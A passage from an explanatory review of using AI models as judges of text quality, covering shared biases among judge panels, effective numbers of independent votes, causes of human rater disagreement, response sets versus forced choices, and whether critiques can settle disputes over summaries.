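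Stronger judges agreed more with the experts but still barely agreed with the crowd. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times larger, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. Narayanan did not establish why the groups differed or which was right. The result comes from one collection, but it shows that an agreement figure can be almost meaningless unless researchers say whose ratings they used.

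### When judges agree with one another

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), by Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, tested whether agreement among several AI judges can substitute for human ratings when those are scarce or unreliable. Three people and five AI judges rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

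| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

Task quality means meeting requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the other two criteria as subjective. On those two, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as human raters agreed with one another, but the judges agreed much less with the human raters.

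Random errors alone would not produce this pattern. If judges and people measured the same quality with unrelated errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about the square root of the product of the first two columns. For linguistic acceptability, that is √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.36, well above the observed 0.21. For task quality, the expected value is 0.50, closer to the observed 0.42. So on the subjective criteria, the judges seem to share preferences that people lack, or the reverse, or both.

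The figures don't show whether the judges or the raters are right. Whether an answer contains invented facts is partly a factual question, so the judges may have caught some that the raters missed. The contrast between objective and subjective criteria also rests on a single objective criterion. The difference between the judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with the raters varied widely by language, from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

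*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern with two kinds of judge, general language models and grading systems called decision models. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels and tended to make the same errors. Suggested causes include reading the criteria too literally, missing human raters' unwritten conventions, overlapping training, and a tendency to avoid top grades, but the data could not distinguish between them.

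### Why a panel keeps a shared bias

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to average several. This works for mistakes that differ from judge to judge. Each judge's score can be written as:

score = quality + shared bias + individual error

Averaging ten judges' scores largely cancels out their individual errors, but not the bias they share. If every judge overrates ornate stories by half a point, so will the panel. The panel may be more misleading than a single judge, because ten matching scores look like strong evidence.

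Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges join the panel, this number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but the actual panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second collection, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Panels can still be useful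 when nobody knows which judge is best, and Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge.

Judges from different companies can also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, although each was right more than 90% of the time. Some of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate judges.

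Adding weaker judges made the errors more diverse but did not always make the panel more accurate. A panel of eleven frontier and small open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the frontier models.

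Mukherjee and colleagues measured what averaging does to agreement with people. They left out one rater and compared that person, single judges and panels with the average of the other two raters. Converted from the angles they report, the correlations are approximately:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimate) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
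| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging judges helps, and on task quality two judges were enough to outperform one person. On the subjective criteria, even an unlimited panel of similar judges would fall slightly short of a single person. This comparison favours the judges, because averaging several people would also reduce their individual errors.

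Some researchers nevertheless defend relying on agreement among AI judges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, evaluated how well 49 models give emotional support. They argue that human ratings of such conversations are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, since the correlation between raters is only about 0.45. They instead justify trust in their instrument partly by the agreement among judges from five model families. They acknowledge that its correlation with human ratings is only about 0.40, and that a measure that allows for tied ratings gives 0.15.

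Inconsistent raters limit how closely any judge can match them, but the raters in the Indian-language study were even less consistent on the subjective criteria and still had something in common that the judges mostly missed. Huang and colleagues have better evidence from another test, in which they scored artificial models after theory had already predicted the ranking. The instrument's scores matched 13 of 16 predictions, a result that doesn't depend on judges agreeing with one another.

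## What counts as a correct judgement when raters disagree?

One news article in the SummEval collection reports that the pundit Paul Merson mocked the footballer Andros Townsend on Twitter for coming on as a substitute with seven minutes left. A summary of the article wrongly says that Merson came on, and it ends with an invitation to click for more Arsenal news. All three experts rated the summary 1 out of 5 for consistency with the article, but they gave it 4, 2 and 3 for fluency. Haldar and colleagues use the median expert rating as the reference label, so the fluency label is 3. A judge that answers 4 loses credit, although one of the experts gave the same rating.

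Whether it is fair to count the judge's 4 as wrong when the reference score is 3 depends on why the experts disagreed. If the expert who gave a 4 overlooked a broken sentence, the judge probably did too. But if the experts object to different kinds of clumsy prose, 4 may be as good an answer as 3.

### Five reasons for disagreement

The summary of the quiet king's story, which describes a medieval kingdom and never mentions Minecraft, could divide raters in several ways.

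| Cause | How two raters might come to disagree | What might bring them together |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One clicks "sound" by mistake | A second look |
| A missed flaw | One never notices that the last words name a video game | Someone pointing it out |
| Unclear instructions | One takes "setting" to mean the kingdom, the other the game | A definition of "setting" |
| Different weights | Both find the summary clear but incomplete, and one cares more about clarity | Agreed priorities |
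| Different tastes | One likes summaries that stay inside the story, the other doesn't | Possibly nothing |

Researchers can't tell from a rating alone which cause produced it, but they can change something and see whether agreement improves. *SummEval* (2020) reports that agreement among its experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 after the first round of rating to 0.71 after the second. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from slips or missed flaws. But the experts had seen one another's first ratings (section 7), which may explain part of the rise.

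Clearer instructions can also help raters agree. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), a study of product-review summaries, alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds. Agreement on relevance improved because fuller guidelines explained how to decide which product details were important. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to show what the writer meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Guidelines can fix both problems, but raters who follow the same rule about which details matter will agree even if users care about other details.

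Another approach is to ask narrower questions. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), raters checked whether a summary contained particular small facts, and alpha was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 among SummEval's crowdworkers. Someone still has to choose which facts to check, so part of the disagreement may have moved to that choice.

Raters also tend to agree more on facts than on what a reader needs. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), agreement among raters of meeting summaries was 0.84 on factuality but 0.68 on whether a summary suited the reader's level of knowledge. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement among SummEval's experts of 0.80 on consistency with the source and 0.40 on relevance. Raters can check a fact against the source, but they have to decide for themselves which facts matter most.

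### How rater error shrinks a gap

Suppose that one of two answers is truly better, and that raters disagree only because they sometimes pick the wrong one. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability r, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = r² + (1 − r)²

Let s = 2r − 1 be the rater's skill, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater. Substituting r = (1 + s)/2 gives A = (1 + s²)/2, so:

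s = √(2A − 1)

For A = 0.75, the rate that Saunders and colleagues report for both answers and critiques, s is about 0.71 and r about 0.85.

Now let one of these raters supply the reference label for a selection method that keeps the better answer with probability a. The rater and the method agree with probability:

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = 1/2 + s(a − 1/2)

The method's lead over chance shrinks by the factor s. A gap is the difference between two such leads, so it shrinks by the same factor. The CD gap of 0.05 in section 2 would therefore appear as about 0.035.

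A smaller gap takes more data to detect. The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so multiplying the gap by 2A − 1 multiplies the number of comparisons by about 1/(2A − 1)².

| Agreement between two raters | How often each is right | A gap of 0.05 appears as | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 0.047 | 1.1 times |
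| 85% | 92% | 0.042 | 1.4 times |
| 75% | 85% | 0.035 | 2 times |
| 65% | 77% | 0.027 | 3.3 times |
| 53% | 62% | 0.012 | 17 times |

The last row uses the rate at which the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed before discussing the proposals. At that rate, a study of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a gap of 0.05.

Pooling several ratings recovers most of the loss. Measured against the five-rater majority from section 5, the gap would appear as about 0.047.

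All of this holds only if errors are independent and equally likely whichever answer is better. Errors that raters share may enlarge a gap or even reverse its sign, and pooling won't remove them.

### Why the same 75% could come from taste

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 85% of people prefer the first answer and 15% prefer the second. Two random raters then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the 2022 research. Collecting more votes on the pair doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because under both, each new rater has an 85% chance of choosing the first answer.

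The explanations have very different consequences for a gap, though. Let the same 15% of people want the opposite of what the majority wants on every pair, and let the CD gap be 0.05 by the majority's standard. By the minority's standard it is −0.05. The average over everyone is:

0.85 × 0.05 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.035

If the disagreement is error, 0.035 underestimates a true gap of 0.05. If it is taste, 0.035 is the average of two real gaps with opposite signs, and for 15% of people, choices based on the model's critiques are better than its verdicts. Pooling the ratings would bring the figure closer to 0.05 in both cases, but in the second case it would do this by outvoting the minority.

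Showing raters the same pair twice could separate some of the causes of disagreement. If random slips explain the disagreement, a rater will repeat the original choice only about 75% of the time. A rater with a firm preference will nearly always repeat that choice, but so will one who misses the same flaw both times. Saunders and colleagues generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers each to monitor quality, which measures how often labelers disagree with each other but not how often a labeler would change their own answer.

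### Do judges notice different things or value different things?

Asking about specific qualities as well as an overall preference gives more information. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 AI judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public collections. Each judge chose an overall winner and also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and measured agreement on an attribute only where both judges had made consistent choices.

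When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 83.6% of attribute judgements. Excluding two judges whose attribute choices depended heavily on presentation order, the figure was 85.9%, compared with 91.9% when the judges chose the same winner. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two pieces of advice on home workouts was better. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight found the first more insightful.

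Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute mattered to each judge:

P(judge prefers answer A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, and each w is how much that attribute counts in the judge's choices. The constant b accounts for any general leaning towards one side, and σ converts the total into a probability. In the workout example, a judge that gives specificity twice the weight of insight would tend to prefer the second answer, and a judge with the opposite weights would tend to prefer the first.

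Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges. Estimates of a judge's weights from separate halves of the data had a reliability of at least 0.91, while the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. When two judges gave definite answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The natural explanation is that they weighted the attributes differently, although they may also have responded to qualities that the comparison left out.

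However, agreement was below this high average on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time. If two judges give opposite answers about which text is more accurate, at least one is wrong, so part of their disagreement is error rather than a difference in priorities.

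This seems to conflict with the SummEval experts' high agreement on consistency. A likely reason for the difference is that summary raters have the article at hand, while checking a chatbot's answer can require outside knowledge. The figures for the AI judges also come only from cases where they disagreed about the winner.

Seven people also agreed less on the winner (57.6%) than on attributes (92.8%) across 21 cases. The researchers picked these cases and asked about only two or three attributes in each, so the result shows that people can agree on attributes and still disagree on the winner, but not how often they do.

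If a judge's errors come partly from how it weights different attributes, changing the weights should reduce them. Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgements fixed and learned new weights from each collection's reference labels. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. But the right weights depended on the collection. Longer answers tended to win in one collection and lose in another, so a judge that treated length the same way in both would look biased in at least one.

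### Five standards for one summary

Whether a judge was right can depend on the standard used. In an example with invented numbers, ten people rate the Minecraft summary as flawed or sound, and we also know which verdicts each would accept as reasonable.

| Raters | What they think | Their choice | Verdicts they find reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A summary of the setting must mention the game | Flawed | Flawed |
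| 1 | It could go either way | Flawed | Both |
| 2 | It could go either way | Sound | Both |
| 1 | The kingdom is the setting, and the game is just a joke | Sound | Sound |
| 3 | They missed the last words and don't know about the game | Sound | Sound |

Suppose the model's verdict is "flawed". It is wrong by one of the following standards and right by others.

| Standard | Result | What has to be true | When it fails |
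|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Sound, by 6 to 4 | Most raters notice what matters | Most raters miss the same flaw, or the minority's wishes matter too |
| Expert opinion | Flawed, if the expert spots the game and thinks it matters | The expert knows more and wants what users want | Experts differ, or have their own priorities |
| A known planted flaw | Flawed, if the writer hid the game on purpose | The planted change really is a flaw | The text has other faults, or people dispute whether the change matters |
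| Distribution of ratings | 40% flawed, 60% sound | Each vote is a considered opinion | Slips and near-arbitrary choices look like opinions |
| Sets of reasonable ratings | 60% accept "flawed", 70% accept "sound" | Raters can recognise every defensible verdict | Raters miss a flaw, or accept almost anything |

A majority vote works badly for hidden flaws because most raters miss them. In the 2022 experiment, unassisted raters found planted flaws 27% of the time. If five such raters worked independently and marked a summary as flawed only when they found the planted flaw, a majority would mark it as flawed 13% of the time. Counting a summary as flawed if any of the five finds the flaw would catch it 79% of the time, but when tastes differ, that rule could mark nearly every summary as flawed, since someone can usually find something to dislike.

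An expert can correct mistakes that most raters share. Saunders and colleagues suggest experiments in which more knowledgeable people supply the reference labels and less knowledgeable people rate with a model's help. Researchers could create the difference in knowledge by hiring non-experts or limiting the raters' time. The design makes most sense when the two groups would agree if they knew the same things. If they want different things, the experiment would count the non-experts' preferences as errors.

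Planted flaws depend least on raters' votes, but they suit some faults better than others. A writer can contradict the passage or leave out an important event, but it is harder to plant dullness that everyone would recognise. Even when we know what a writer left out, raters can disagree about how much it matters. In the Minecraft example, the rater who regards the game as a joke would dispute that leaving it out is a flaw.

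Keeping the whole distribution at least preserves the minority view. A judge could earn credit for predicting that 40% of people would call the summary flawed, instead of guessing the majority's choice. But of the six raters (60%) who chose "sound", three missed the game and two could have chosen either verdict, so only one firmly holds the view that all six are recorded as holding.

### Letting raters give more than one answer

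*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of raters who find several verdicts reasonable but may choose only one. It calls the instruction to choose one verdict a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which raters select every verdict they consider reasonable.

An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, splits the variation in ratings into three parts:

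observed choices = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would consistently give each response set if they worked carefully. E describes their errors, such as overlooking the last line of the story. F describes how raters choose when they find more than one verdict reasonable. In the Minecraft example, three raters accept only "flawed" and three accept either verdict. Depending on how those three choose, "flawed" will get between 30% and 60% of the votes, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

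This can lead researchers to select the wrong judge. Suppose everyone accepts either verdict on 40 of 100 summaries but only one verdict on the other 60. When both verdicts are acceptable, people happen to choose "flawed".

- Judge A gives the right verdict on all 60 clear summaries but chooses "sound" on the other 40. It matches people's forced choices 60% of the time.
- Judge B gets 15 of the clear summaries wrong but chooses "flawed" on the other 40. It matches people 85% of the time.

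Judge B scores higher when each rater must choose a single verdict. When raters can give a response set, meaning every verdict they consider acceptable, judge A's verdicts are acceptable 100% of the time and judge B's 85%.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 real rating tasks, with nine commercial models as judges. Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one example, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard forced-choice method.

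The 31% is the largest difference, not a typical one. The measure of performance also relies on response sets. For example, an item counts as toxic if more than a chosen share of raters include "toxic" among their reasonable answers. Someone who thinks only people's first choice matters could reject that measure. Still, forced choices discard information that no later calculation can fully restore, and Guerdan and colleagues point out that this is true even if researchers keep the full distribution of votes.

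Response sets still require somebody to set the threshold. If 60% of raters accept the verdict that the Minecraft summary is flawed, it counts as flawed at a threshold of 50% but not at 65%. A developer who wants to block harmful text might choose a low threshold, while one who wants to avoid needless revisions might choose a high one.

Collecting response sets may take only modest extra work. Guerdan and colleagues estimate that about 100 ratings, collected both as forced choices and as response sets, are enough to reconstruct response sets reasonably well for data that contain only forced choices. They suggest that response sets may even be quicker for yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to settle borderline cases, though long lists of options could take more thought.

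### Experts or the crowd?

Most of these standards also depend on who does the rating. SummEval used both crowdworkers and experts with a background in summarization research. At first, the crowdworkers agreed with each other more than the experts did, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41, so they would have been the better standard if agreement were the only criterion. The experts reached higher agreement than the crowdworkers only after their second round.

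The crowd and the experts applied different standards. *SummEval* reports a correlation close to zero between their average ratings. *Rating Roulette* reports that alpha between the two groups was highest for relevance, at 0.25, and that the experts agreed least among themselves on relevance. On fluency, Haldar and colleagues found an alpha of −0.39 between the groups. That is almost as low as Gemma 3's −0.42, so a group of people can look almost as bad as a poorly calibrated judge.

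*SummEval* treats the result as evidence that good ratings are hard to crowdsource. But ordinary readers may want something different from researchers, in which case the experts' opinions wouldn't be the right standard for news summaries. The details favour the first explanation. The crowdworkers gave very similar ratings on all four criteria, as if they had a single overall impression. Their ratings also depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary (section 7), so they may have been rating how much they liked the story.

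The experts are therefore the safer standard for consistency, because they could check it and mostly agreed. They are a much weaker standard for relevance, because three researchers who disagree about which facts are important can't show what newspaper readers want. Neither can a crowd that may not have rated the summaries at all. A better test would recruit the intended readers, explain the criteria with examples, and ask some of them to rate the same summaries twice.

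### What can a critique settle?

A critique can change a rater's verdict by supplying information the rater didn't have. Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques might reconcile raters this way, for example by pointing out a slur or a subtle implication that some of them hadn't recognised. They did not test this but propose it as future research.

The critique in the Minecraft example is that the setting is a video game. The three raters who missed the last words can check this against the story. If all three change their verdict, the number who answer "flawed" rises from 4 of 10 to 7 of 10, and the majority label reverses. Yet the share of rater pairs that agree rises only from 47% to 53%. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a critique helped, because a critique can correct the label while leaving raters almost as divided as before.

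Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) compared crowdworkers who judged claims using standard evidence with others who read AI-written summaries of it. Those who read summaries agreed with each other more in every category of truthfulness but one. Like the annotators in section 5 who adopted GPT-4's suggested labels, they may have learned something or deferred to the AI. To find out which, researchers could show raters some critiques known to be false. Raters who accept these as readily as true ones are deferring to the critic.

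A critique has a harder time fixing unclear instructions. It can reveal that one rater took "setting" to mean the kingdom and another took it to mean the game, but the person who commissioned the summary has to say which was intended.

A critique helps less when raters have noticed the same things but weigh them differently. The 11 judges who preferred one workout answer and the 8 who preferred the other already agreed about which was more specific. Pointing that out again would add nothing, although an argument that beginners need specific instructions might persuade some of them to weigh specificity differently. A critique with evidence could help much more on factual accuracy, where the AI judges often disagreed. The most useful critiques for settling disputes are therefore probably those that make a claim a rater can check.

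A critique cannot show that a rater's taste is wrong. Saunders and colleagues accept that critiques may not make sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks, at least without a specified way to resolve disagreements. They also suggest that a strong critic could list many possible objections to a text, so that each rater could rank the ones that matter to them instead of having to find them all. A developer could then adapt the model to each person's preferences. In the Minecraft example, a rater who ranks the omission of the game first would get a summary that mentions it, while a rater who prefers summaries that stay inside the story could get a summary that keeps the medieval kingdom.
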